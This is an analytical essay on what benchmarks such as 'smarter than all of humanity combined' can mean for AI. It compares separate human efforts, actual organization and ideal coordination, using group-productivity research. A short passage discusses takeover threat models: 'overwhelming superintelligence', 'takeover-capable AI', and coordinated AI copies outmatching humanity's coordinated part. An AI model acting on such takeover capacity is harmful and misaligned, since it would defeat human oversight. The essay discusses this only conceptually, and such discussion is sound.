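# What "all of humanity combined" should mean as a benchmark for AI: separate efforts, actual organization or ideal coordination

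## What does it mean to say that an AI outperforms all of humanity combined?

Superintelligence, or ASI, is the usual name for AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers compare the AI with one person, usually a very able one, and others with the whole species at once. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made both comparisons on 22 January 2026, in a conversation with the BlackRock chief executive Larry Fink at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year" and that by 2030 or 2031 it would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively". NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End* (2026) gives this wording, but its punctuation runs the two dates together. PPC Land's *Musk predicts AI will surpass all humanity by 2030 in Davos talk* (2026) separates them and gives 2027 as Musk's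 latest date for AI that is smarter than any individual.

The forecasts are about four years apart, so Musk presumably thinks the later one is much harder to satisfy. Someone checking the earlier one could start by picking a task, finding the person who does it best and comparing the machine with that person. For the later one, which is about humanity, a forecaster has to say who takes part, whether they talk to each other and who decides what they work on. The word "collectively" settles none of this. NDTV's *Elon Musk Sees AI Outsmarting 'All Of Humanity' In Next Five Years* (2026) uses "combined" instead, which doesn't settle it either. If anything, the two words suggest different things, since people act collectively when they act as a body, whereas anyone can combine the results of people who have never met.

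Early definitions kept to the single person. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints. The comparison with everyone at once has a well-known source in the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014). One of his figures plots the capability of the most advanced AI system against time, with horizontal lines for the system to cross on its way up. The lowest, the "human baseline", stands for a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. Above it lies the "civilization baseline", where the system equals "the combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". Higher still comes "strong superintelligence", a level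 vastly greater than humanity's combined resources of intellect. (Bostrom anchors the baselines to 2014; whether they ought to rise with time is a separate argument.)

Musk's "any human" and Good's "any man however clever" fall somewhere between Bostrom's two baselines. Both refer to the best expert, meaning the most capable living person at a given task, working alone with ordinary tools. A typical adult is much easier to outperform. Each comparison has a bar, the level of performance an AI must exceed to win. One can usually find the bar for the best expert by looking at what that person does.

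The civilization baseline is harder to place, partly because of how Bostrom describes groups. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the forms superintelligence might take, lists two ways to improve a collective intellect: add more minds or organize the existing ones better. The same eight billion people would therefore have a different combined capability if they were organized differently, and the line on the figure would move even if nobody had learned anything. Bostrom also writes that human collectives are full of inefficiencies, because the members of a large group almost never share a single purpose. His phrase "contemporary humanity" hints that the baseline includes those inefficiencies, but a reader who takes "capability" to mean what people could do if they all worked toward the same goal will draw the line higher.

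The same question comes up over what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, such as hacking, strategizing and technology research. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary in the same series, he says an AI has one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. The world's security engineers, for example, work for many thousands of employers, and many of them keep what they know from their competitors. An AI might hack past all of them as they work now and still fail against the same engineers working as one team.

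### Each person, or everyone together

"Outperforms all humans" is ambiguous even before the question of organization comes up. Suppose a translation agency employs ten translators who each finish eight pages a day, and it buys a machine that finishes twenty. The machine outperforms each translator, but together they finish eighty pages, four times what the machine does. "Outperforms all the translators" can refer to either comparison, and the gap between the two becomes enormous when the ten people are replaced by a whole profession.

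The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) has this ambiguity. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The call doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could be clearly better than any living chemist at chemistry, any living lawyer at law, and so on through nearly every field, yet be unable to match the output of the chemical industry or the legal profession. The prohibition covers such a system if "all humans" means each human, but not if it means everyone together.

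The each-person meaning is probably the intended one. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", and quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on systems that could soon "surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks". Next to "most individuals", "all humans" looks like the far end of the same scale: the machine overtakes one person after another until nobody is left in front. Still, that is an inference from neighbouring sentences. (The press release also has "most" tasks where the statement has "essentially all", which lowers the bar in another way.)

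The each-person version is easy to state unambiguously. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s that asked experts about machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The respondents' median probability for such a machine was 10% within two years of the arrival of human-level machine intelligence, and 75% within thirty. Because "every human" refers to people one at a time, these figures don't apply to outperforming humanity combined, which the respondents weren't asked about.

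Journalists sometimes compare AI with all humans combined instead. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) wrote for Fortune that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman sees the world slipping past human-level AI toward "superintelligence", which the article explains as AI "that would be smarter than all humans combined". Only the word "superintelligence" is in quotation marks in the article, so the explanation is Kahn's and shouldn't count as evidence of where Altman himself sets the bar. The explanation makes clear that the comparison is with humans together rather than with each human, but leaves open how to combine them.

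Other definitions compare the machine with a group far smaller than all of humanity. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a superintelligent system to surpass "expert ensembles" in every family of tasks on a test battery, with both working under the same constraints, including price caps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses large organizations of humans as the comparison.

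People who worry about AI taking control from humanity have proposed new terms to separate the meanings. One proposal is "overwhelming superintelligence", for an AI so far beyond humanity as a whole that people could keep up only by changing drastically, for instance by augmenting their own intelligence or relying on other powerful AI to watch over it. "Superintelligence" alone would then mean a system smarter than any one person. Those who favour the distinction tend to think that the weaker kind is dangerous but not necessarily fatal.

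Some people who share the worry dislike the new term, because whether an AI overwhelms humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as on the AI's intelligence. A fairly modest system might overwhelm people who use only a fraction of their strength. A rival term, "takeover-capable AI", names the danger directly without comparing intelligence. Others point out that a developer can run many copies of a system, and that if the copies coordinate well, it makes little sense to assess them one by one. On this argument, a cautious observer would compare the sum of all machine intelligence with the sum of all human intelligence. A correction to the argument replaces the human total with the part that people can effectively coordinate. The correction seems right, at least for a contest between the two sides. It also changes what has to be measured, because the size of that part depends on institutions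 and communication as much as on how clever people are.

### Three readings of "combined"

Some critics doubt that the idea of humanity's combined intelligence is usable at all. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort definitions of human-level AI by the values built into them and ask, among other things, whether each one treats intelligence as belonging to isolated individuals or to groups. They credit Bostrom with including groups, but add that the collective intelligence of all humanity "seems difficult, if not impossible, to operationalize", that is, to define in a measurable way.

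As a remark about the bare phrase this is hard to dispute. But some of the difficulty has a definite source, and a formula from *Superminds Test* brings it out. *Superminds Test* (2026) asks when a society of AI agents achieves more than its members. Write f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ for what each of n agents produces alone, and I for the interaction structure, meaning who exchanges what with whom. The output of the group is then

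g(f₁, …, fₙ, I),

and the group shows collective intelligence when this exceeds the largest of the individual f's, which is to say when the group beats its best member. The output depends on I as well as on the f's. Agents that never read one another's work amount to n independent agents, however capable each of them may be. Put people in place of the agents, and "all of humanity combined" gives the f's and leaves I blank.

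The phrase "all of humanity combined" has three natural readings. On the separate-efforts reading, humanity's performance is what people achieve working in parallel without communicating, with their results added up or the best one kept. On the actual-organization reading, it is what existing firms, markets, universities and states achieve, with their current allocation of effort and their inefficiencies. On the ideal-coordination reading, it is the best the same people could achieve with a shared goal, the best division of work and free communication.

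Suppose a dog goes missing in a town of ten thousand. If everyone searches separately, without communicating, several thousand people will look in the same park and hardly anyone will try the railway cutting. As the town is actually organized, the owner puts up posters, a few dozen neighbours help and the rest go to work. With ideal coordination, each person searches a different area and everyone hears of any sighting immediately.

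Ideal coordination can never do worse than separate efforts or actual organization, since people who coordinate perfectly could choose to work apart or copy their existing institutions. Which of the other two does better depends on the task. The town as actually organized may well take longer to find the dog than ten thousand uncoordinated searchers would, because hardly anyone is looking, but no number of uncoordinated people could run a railway. Ideal coordination is also a generous assumption about humanity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists, among the limits on human groups, the low rate at which people can pass information by speech and writing, and the many problems of coordinating a society in which each member is unique.

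### Four kinds of task

How much the choice of reading matters depends on the type of task. In an additive task, such as translating documents or clearing snow from a town's pavements, everyone's output can be summed. A search task, such as finding a lost dog or finding a proof that other mathematicians can check, is over once any one person succeeds. A joint-specialism task needs more kinds of knowledge than one person can hold. Making an advanced chip is an extreme case, and a more familiar one is open-heart surgery, which needs a surgeon, an anaesthetist and someone to run the heart-lung machine. An indivisible task cannot usefully be split. Two people can't steer one car through traffic better than one can, and a crowd of advisers is little help to a chess player with seconds left.

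These types draw heavily on psychologist Ivan Steiner's *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), which classified the tasks that groups perform. Steiner distinguished tasks that a group can divide from "unitary" tasks that it can't, and considered how members' contributions combine. In an additive task, the contributions are summed. In a disjunctive task, the group adopts one member's answer. In a conjunctive task, everyone must perform, so the weakest member limits the group's performance, as with climbers on one rope. In a discretionary task, the members choose how to weigh their contributions.

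Additive tasks are the same as in Steiner's scheme. Search tasks are his disjunctive tasks, restricted to those where other people can recognize a success. Without that restriction, a billion attempts might contain the right answer and nobody would know which it was. "Indivisible" is narrower than his "unitary", which includes a tug-of-war, where the effort of extra people still adds up. Joint-specialism tasks have no category of their own in his scheme and would fall among the divisible ones, where the group has to match members to parts of the job. Conjunctive tasks, where the weakest participant limits the group, drop out because humanity doesn't have to include its weakest members in an attempt. Real projects mix the types. Developing a drug involves a search for a molecule, many hours of routine laboratory work and several professions that can't do one another's jobs.

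The choice of reading matters little for the chess move, but it almost entirely determines the result for the chip. Eight billion people who never communicate will not produce a chip, so an AI that produced a single working one would outperform them all. A forecast that AI will be smarter than all of humanity by a date such as 2031 therefore can't be judged right or wrong until someone specifies how the people in "all of humanity combined" are assumed to coordinate.

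## What could humanity do if everyone worked separately?

On the separate-efforts reading, nobody exchanges anything, so the interaction structure I drops out of g(f₁, …, fₙ, I), leaving only the individual results f₁ to fₙ. A forecaster still has to choose a rule for combining them. "The sum of everyone's efforts" could mean adding the outputs, keeping only the best output, or counting the task as done once anybody has done it. For the same eight billion people, the benchmark can equal the best expert's output if only the best is kept, or be a billion times higher if the outputs are added.

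### Adding outputs or keeping the best one

Adding suits tasks where every extra unit is worth having. Humanity's output is then

f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ,

which equals n times the average. Suppose the fastest transcriber of old parish registers gets through 400 entries a day and the average person manages 50. The world's 8.3 billion people would transcribe 415 billion entries a day between them, about a billion times what the best expert does. An AI a thousand times faster than the best expert would have to run as slightly more than a million copies to match that.

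Nobody wants the sum of eight billion bridge designs, however, because a town builds one bridge. There the sensible rule is to keep the best:

max(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ).

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) illustrates the difference with two departments of a firm. A research department prefers 100 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 101 good ones, since it will develop only the best. A marketing department prefers 101 good salespeople to 100 poor ones and one outstanding one, since it collects the revenue from all of them.

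It is tempting to assume that the best of eight billion attempts must be far better than anything one expert could produce. Whether it is depends on why people's results differ. Terwiesch and Xu treat a result as the sum of the solver's expertise, the gain from effort and random noise. Put expertise and effort together as skill, s, and call the noise luck, l. Each person's result is then

fᵢ = sᵢ + lᵢ.

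If luck plays no part, the person with the largest s, the best expert, also has the largest f, and everyone else's attempts add nothing. If everyone in the world multiplied ten-digit numbers in their heads, the best performance would be roughly that of the best mental calculator. People have good and bad days, so the second-best calculator would sometimes come out ahead. Terwiesch and Xu's example of a job where luck plays almost no part is adapting an existing process design to a new production site.

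In another of their examples, 1,000 equally skilled designers each submit a logo for a football World Cup. The designers can't know the judges' taste, so their scores differ only by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the winner would score about 92 on average. An AI that always scored 75 would usually beat any given designer but almost never win the competition.

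Each additional person raises the expected maximum by less than the one before. With n attempts, the best is expected to exceed the average by about Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.56/n) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts the share of attempts below a level into that level's distance from the average. This approximation is close, though slightly too high when n is small. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives exact averages of 3.04 for 500 attempts, 3.85 for 10,000 and 6.09 for a billion. For ten billion, somewhat more than the world's population, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 6.45. Going from a thousand experts to a population millions of times larger therefore only about doubles the lift, even if all the newcomers are as skilled as the experts. In most fields they aren't, so the maximum depends mainly on how many people come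 close to the top.

The bell curve is an assumption. Terwiesch and Xu instead use the Gumbel distribution for luck, in which very high values are more common. With that distribution, the best of 1,000 equally skilled attempts lies about 5.4 standard deviations above a typical one. The bar would therefore be higher than the bell curve's 3.2 in fields where a single attempt occasionally succeeds on a huge scale.

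Luck also makes the best expert hard to identify. If the field is large and results depend partly on chance, whoever comes first in one trial is unlikely to come first in the next. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that when two scores are imperfectly correlated, the chance that one person tops both shrinks towards one in n as the number of contestants, n, grows. A forecaster who takes the standing record as the best expert's level may therefore have applied the best-of-many rule without noticing, and compared the AI with one person's luckiest performance.

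### When one success is enough

For a search task, the useful quantity is the chance that at least one person succeeds. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, give it as

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance that one person solves the problem. Each person fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and in every other case somebody has succeeded.

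Lorge and Solomon examined whether discussion had really helped the students in a well-known experiment by Shaw, who gave puzzles to five groups of four and to 21 people working alone. The groups did much better. Lorge and Solomon calculated how often groups would succeed if talking made no difference and a group solved a puzzle whenever it happened to include someone who could solve it alone. In one puzzle, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a small boat. Three of the 21 individuals solved it, or one in seven, so a group of four should succeed 46% of the time. Three of the five groups did, which is well within what chance would produce. On a similar puzzle about missionaries and cannibals, no individual succeeded, so the calculation predicts that no group would, but three did. Five groups are too few to settle much either way.

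The formula has been more useful as a baseline. Hoppe, in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, notes that it lets groups outperform individuals simply by having more members, so a researcher can look for any benefit of interaction on top of that. (Other experimenters build the baseline from real people, by pooling the results of a nominal group whose members worked alone.)

Applying the formula to the whole species is a big step from applying it to four students. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem. If 8.3 billion people try independently, the expected number of solvers is 8.3 and the chance of at least one is about 99.98%. The result is sensitive to p. If each person's chance is one in a hundred billion, the chance that anyone succeeds drops to about 8%.

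The result is even more sensitive to the assumption that people work independently. People who learned from the same textbooks tend to try the same things. Suppose all 8.3 billion people pick from the same 1,000 approaches, and each approach either works for everyone who tries it or for nobody. More than eight million people try each approach, but only 1,000 of the attempts are independent. If each approach has the same one-in-a-billion chance of working, P falls to about one in a million. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving the problem would be far below the bar set by 8.3 billion independent attempts and a thousand times above the bar set by 1,000, although people are equally able and work equally hard in both cases.

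Is 1,000 approaches a realistic number? Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, measured how often people repeat one another when they come up with ideas in parallel. They collected 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from five sets of students and estimated how many different ideas there were to find, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. If someone keeps netting the same fish and throwing them back, the lake is probably small. When there are T ideas in all and each is equally likely to occur to someone, n attempts produce on average

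T(1 − e^(−n/T))

different ones. Their estimate of T was about 1,000 for the narrowest subject and over 2,000 for the broader ones, even with an unlimited supply of similar people.

Repetition hardly matters in an ordinary brainstorming exercise, and Kornish and Ulrich found little of it in their samples. With T at 1,000, the first 300 attempts yield about 260 different ideas. But 10,000 attempts yield practically all 1,000, and the remaining billions of people add almost nothing. The students had similar training, so T would surely be larger for humanity, and ideas for consumer products may be a poor guide to ideas for proofs. Still, T would have to be enormously larger for eight billion people to produce anywhere near eight billion different ideas.

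Kornish and Ulrich also found that the ideas many people had tended to be more valuable than the unusual ones. Duplicated effort is therefore less of a problem when people are thinking of new products, because it goes to the better ideas. But when people have worked on a mathematical problem for a century, the popular approaches have presumably failed already, so humanity's chances depend on the few people who try something unusual.

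### What separate workers can't do

All of these rules fail when a task requires more knowledge than any one person has. In Lorge and Solomon's second model, a puzzle has two stages, and some people can solve only the first while others can solve only the second. A group that talks can still solve the whole puzzle, because one member can hand a half-finished solution to another. Suppose 15% of people can do only the first stage, another 15% only the second, and nobody can do both. A random group of four that shares its results will succeed about 20% of the time, and a group of fifty will almost never fail. If people work separately, each person's chance of success, p, is zero, so 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is zero for any n.

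The other two rules don't produce an advanced chip either. If each of a billion people makes the part they understand, adding the results gives a pile of unassembled parts, and keeping the best result gives only one part.

Separate efforts also need some coordination, even on the tasks that suit them, because somebody has to work out which of eight billion answers is best. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?*, a paper on the burden of evaluating ideas, mentions that IBM once had 50 managers spend several weeks reviewing 50,000 ideas. If they divided the ideas evenly, each manager had 1,000 to read. At that rate, reviewing one idea from every person alive would take 8.3 million managers several weeks. They would also have to talk to each other to agree on a standard and compare their favourites.

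Similar help is necessary before the work starts. Terwiesch and Xu describe how InnoCentive, which posted firms' scientific problems to a pool of 95,000 outside solvers, first worked with each firm to state its problem clearly. They warn that a contest doesn't suit a highly complex problem with ill-defined interfaces, where it is unclear how one part should fit another, because coordinating the solvers would cost too much. Contests work on pieces that someone has already separated from a larger job. Even then the attempts aren't entirely separate, because in their model each solver puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows. The wider choice of solutions can make up for this, but multiplying one person's full effort by the number of entrants will overstate how much work the crowd does.

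Additive tasks usually need a coordinator too. If a million people each choose one page at random from a million pages of parish registers, they will transcribe only about 632,000 different pages, because many will choose the same ones. The simple sum of individual efforts is correct only if someone assigns the work or it is already divided, as when people clear the snow outside their own front doors.

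If everyone worked strictly separately, people would duplicate much of each other's work, and a great many answers would go unread. People usually imagine a version in which someone also distributes the tasks, reads every submission and always recognizes the best one. There may be good reasons to allow this help, but it involves a great deal of work that no human in the comparison has done, so anyone who includes it in a benchmark should state that assumption.

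### Adding up brains

The best-known attempt to quantify all of humanity adds up brains instead of results. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, reconstructs how the inventor Ray Kurzweil dated the singularity, his name for a profound and disruptive change in human capability. Kurzweil assumes 10¹⁶ computations per second are enough to reproduce the workings of one brain, and multiplies by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ for the species. He expects that by the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new computers would then total 10²⁶, matching all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶, so a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil puts the singularity at 2045.

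AI Impacts finds several gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares the brains that exist with the computers produced in one year, when he should compare them with all the computers in use, though the two totals may not differ much if hardware wears out quickly. He doesn't explain why the great disruption should come only when machines have a billion times humanity's capacity. Hardware is also useless without software. Kurzweil accepts this elsewhere in the book, and expects researchers to learn enough about the brain to supply the software in time. Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation earlier, in *Brain limits*, and expected a single computer to have abilities equivalent to "a billion to a trillion human beings" once people could write software to take advantage of the hardware.

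Even with perfect software, the sum would be a poor guide to which tasks the machines could win, because it adds up capacity, while the rules for separate efforts combine results. The total of 10²⁶ is the same whether people are building a chip factory, all solving the same arithmetic problem or asleep. It therefore doesn't account for organization, and in that respect it belongs with the separate-efforts reading. It might give a rough idea of the relative volume of work for additive tasks, but it is useless for an indivisible task such as choosing a chess move.

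A year's production of computers is also scattered over millions of devices, which someone would have to organize. Kurzweil answers that machines have advantages over people, including greater accuracy and the ability to run constantly at peak capacity. As AI Impacts points out, having some advantages doesn't make the machines better overall. Kurzweil in effect compares well-organized machines with badly organized humans, and that comparison isn't justified just because the two totals are equal.

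### One agent with everyone's abilities

Another way to combine people is to imagine a single agent with all their skills. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, observes that an individual can learn only a small part of what there is to learn, and that people can't simply copy their skills to one another to create "a union function of all human capabilities", as an AI could in theory. He then considers an agent with the combined abilities of the machines of 2020, which could already translate between hundreds of languages and win most games. He thinks it would outperform any person when averaged over all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole seen as a single agent".

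That claim depends heavily on averaging over "all possible problems". These include a vast number that no human could attempt, so a machine could score higher on average while doing worse at most of the jobs people care about. Yampolskiy also gives no argument for the part he qualifies with "perhaps". But he is right to separate the two comparisons, and his idea of a union of human capabilities helps to show how much they differ.

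No individual could match, on every task, an agent that performed each one exactly as well as the best living person at it. Against eight billion people working separately, the agent would have mixed results. It would tie on tasks of pure skill, because the person it equals is already among the eight billion. It would lose the logo competition, where it has one entry against thousands, and it would lose badly at transcribing parish registers. But it could in principle design an advanced chip alone, because it would have every specialism the job requires, while the separate people would produce nothing. Humanity "seen as a single agent" could presumably design the chip too, because its chip designers can ask its chemists for help.

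## What does humanity achieve as it is actually organized?

On the actual-organization reading, the AI has to beat humanity with the firms, universities and markets that connect people, so chip designers can ask chemists for help. The difficulty of the benchmark depends on how many people work on the task and how much the way they work together reduces what they achieve.

Counting only the people who actually do a task can lower the bar enormously. Suppose 2,000 volunteers transcribe parish registers at the average rate of 50 entries each per day, for a daily total of 100,000. The AI from the earlier example, which needed more than a million copies to match everyone alive, produces 400,000 entries a day, so a single copy would produce more than all the volunteers combined.

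Such a victory would be weak evidence about human ability, since most people ignore parish registers because they have other things to do. The same applies to search tasks, where n in the formula for at least one success becomes the number of people who actually try. For an open problem in mathematics, that may be only a few dozen. Far more people try when there is money to be made, so this reading sets a high bar for making chips and a low one for work that nobody pays for.

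### What groups lose

Steiner, whose classification of tasks came up earlier, expressed the losses from working together as

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

Potential productivity is the most a group could produce if its members used their abilities and tools as well as the task allows. Process loss is the difference between that and what they actually produce. Four removal men who can each lift 60 kilograms should be able to lift a 240-kilogram piano. If the heaviest piano they can lift weighs 200 kilograms, their process loss is 40 kilograms. Some of that may be a loss of motivation, with each man holding back a little because nobody can tell how hard he is lifting. The rest is a loss of coordination, because the men lift at slightly different moments or get in each other's way. Measuring each man's effort would help with motivation but not with coordination.

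A group's potential productivity is what it would achieve with ideal coordination, and for most tasks nobody can observe it. Psychologists usually compare a real group with a nominal group instead, meaning the same number of people working separately, with their results pooled. This compares actual organization with separate efforts. If the nominal group does better, the real group's process loss (its shortfall from potential) is at least as large as the difference, since its members could also have worked separately. A real group that does better may still fall far short of its potential.

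Brainstorming is the standard example of a group doing worse than the same number of people working separately. Alex Osborn, who popularized the method in the 1950s, claimed that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test of this claim in 1958, described in Diehl and Stroebe's *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (1987). People brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. They then pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, counting duplicate ideas once. These nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. Of the 22 such experiments Diehl and Stroebe list, 18 found that nominal groups produced more ideas, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

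Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause. One possible cause was free riding, in which people slack off because nobody can tell who contributed what, or because they expect others to do well enough without them. In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys from Tübingen spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign guest workers, either alone or in groups of four. The researchers told half of them that each person's ideas would be assessed individually. This raised output, as it should if people had been free riding. But even with individual assessment, the real groups averaged 32 ideas and the nominal groups 84. The nominal groups also had more good ideas, about 13 to 3.

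Fear of criticism didn't explain the gap either. Students working alone had far fewer ideas when they believed judges were listening behind a one-way mirror. But in a later experiment, real groups had far fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, whether or not the groups expected outsiders to judge them.

The fourth experiment suggested that coordination mattered. Sixty students, in sets of four, suggested ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. In three of the five conditions, they sat in separate rooms with signal lights that showed when someone else was speaking. Some had to wait until all the lights were off before speaking, and others could ignore them.

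| How the four people worked | Waited for a turn | Heard the others | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, with lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
| Separate rooms, with lights only | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 102.67 |
| Alone, without lights | No | No | 106.00 |

Having to wait to speak roughly halved the number of ideas, even for people who couldn't hear anyone else. There were only three sets of people in each condition, so the smaller differences mean little. The real groups had speaking time to spare, since talk filled only 73% of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that people can keep only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which stops them from developing new ones. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of this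 research, also identifies taking turns as the major cause.

A firm that calls a meeting to come up with ideas will probably get fewer than its employees would have had separately. It could easily avoid this loss by having them work in separate rooms and then merging their lists.

### Groups that beat their best member

On some problems the result reverses. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) asked people to crack a code in which ten letters stood for the ten digits. On each trial, they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, then guessed something about the code and learned whether they were right. For instance, if two different letters add up to a two-letter answer, the answer's first letter must stand for 1, because two different digits total at most 17.

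Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone, and they proposed more complex equations. Going from three people to five made no difference. According to Scientific American, pairs did no better than two people working separately. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) also found that groups of three beat the best individuals at arithmetic puzzles with letters in place of digits.

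AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) mentions a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Group members solving a crossword can check each word against the clue and the crossing letters, so they can catch each other's mistakes and prove to the rest that an answer is right. Someone making a crossword has many choices with no single right answer.

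How groups compare with individuals also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) varied the complexity of a single type of task. Participants tried to assign students to dormitory rooms that suited them without breaking a set of rules. The same people worked first alone, so the researchers could measure individual skill, and then in teams with a text chat, according to *Empirica*, which describes the software behind the experiment. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex versions but not on simple ones, presumably because the simple versions left little to gain from talking.

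But groups don't always have the advantage on complex tasks. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) compares individuals with pairs who classified wildlife photographs, and concludes that on complex tasks the burden of coordinating can outweigh the benefit of working together. Its complex tasks required more specialist knowledge, whereas a complex room assignment has more students, rooms and rules to keep track of. Perhaps a second person helps when there is more to divide up or check, but only distracts when neither partner recognizes the animal.

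*The Task Space* reports an experiment with a much wider range of tasks, in which 1,231 participants worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Groups beat a randomly chosen member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 93% of conditions, but they beat its best member in only 26%. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. They did well at unscrambling words and badly at moral reasoning. The best predictor of their advantage was whether people could show an answer to be correct. On the room-assignment task, groups again gained on individuals as difficulty rose, but this time they did not overtake the best one. At the arcade game Whac-a-Mole, they fell further behind as difficulty rose.

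Whether groups do better than people working separately also depends on how the separate results are combined. When participants thought up ways to sort food into categories, groups had on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best member of a nominal group. They may still have had fewer ideas than a nominal group's merged lists, because three people working separately could together have up to three times as many ideas as the best of them. Brainstorming experiments compare groups with merged lists, which is why they find a loss where *The Task Space* finds a gain.

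Humanity as it is organized can achieve less than the same people would working separately, as when they brainstorm in meetings, or more, as when they check one another's reasoning.

### Firms as a comparison for superintelligence

Laboratory experiments on small groups of strangers are a weak guide to how a company with 100,000 employees performs. Firms train people and keep teams together for years, which probably reduces their losses from working as a group. AI Impacts cites a 2015 experiment by McHaney and colleagues in which groups with a history of working together were better at detecting deception than newly formed ones. It also cites Woolley and colleagues, who found in 2010 that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A group's success was more closely related to how well its members coordinated than to their average intelligence or the intelligence of its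 smartest member.

AI Impacts gives everyday examples of groups doing what no member could do alone. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than anyone who works there, and a trivia team can answer more questions than any of its members. The therapists' example is additive and needs hardly any organization, because they could do as well in ten separate practices. The hospital depends on organization because many treatments are joint-specialism tasks. Organizations also save effort by teaching people how to do their jobs, which is usually easier than having them work it out for themselves.

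Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues that corporations are superhuman only at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than let its strongest player choose the moves, and it would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov also won his chess game against "the World".

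"Parallel" is a slightly misleading word for aircraft design, because thousands of engineers who never communicated wouldn't produce an airliner. A reader commenting on an article by AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses "parallel" only for minds that don't communicate and "collective" for organized ones, such as Boeing's engineers.

Adding people doesn't make an organization think faster, either. AISafety.info points out that no number of programmers will write an operating system in one minute. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but any thinking Target did about shoplifting happened months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures.

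AISafety.info adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. This argument is about firms full of average people, so it doesn't apply to humanity, which included Einstein. But humanity as it is organized may not put such a person on the right problem. Einstein was working as a patent examiner in Bern when he published special relativity in 1905.

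Arbital puts corporate strategy in the same class as Go. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, can combine many people's forecasts into a better one, though few firms run them. Nobody has found an equivalent for combining plans. Arbital concludes that corporations are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. The article offers no data for this, but the claim fits the poor results for moral reasoning in *The Task Space*, since a good strategy is also hard to prove right in advance. If Arbital is correct, an AI that could beat one excellent strategist would beat most firms at strategy, but might still be far from replacing Boeing's engineers.

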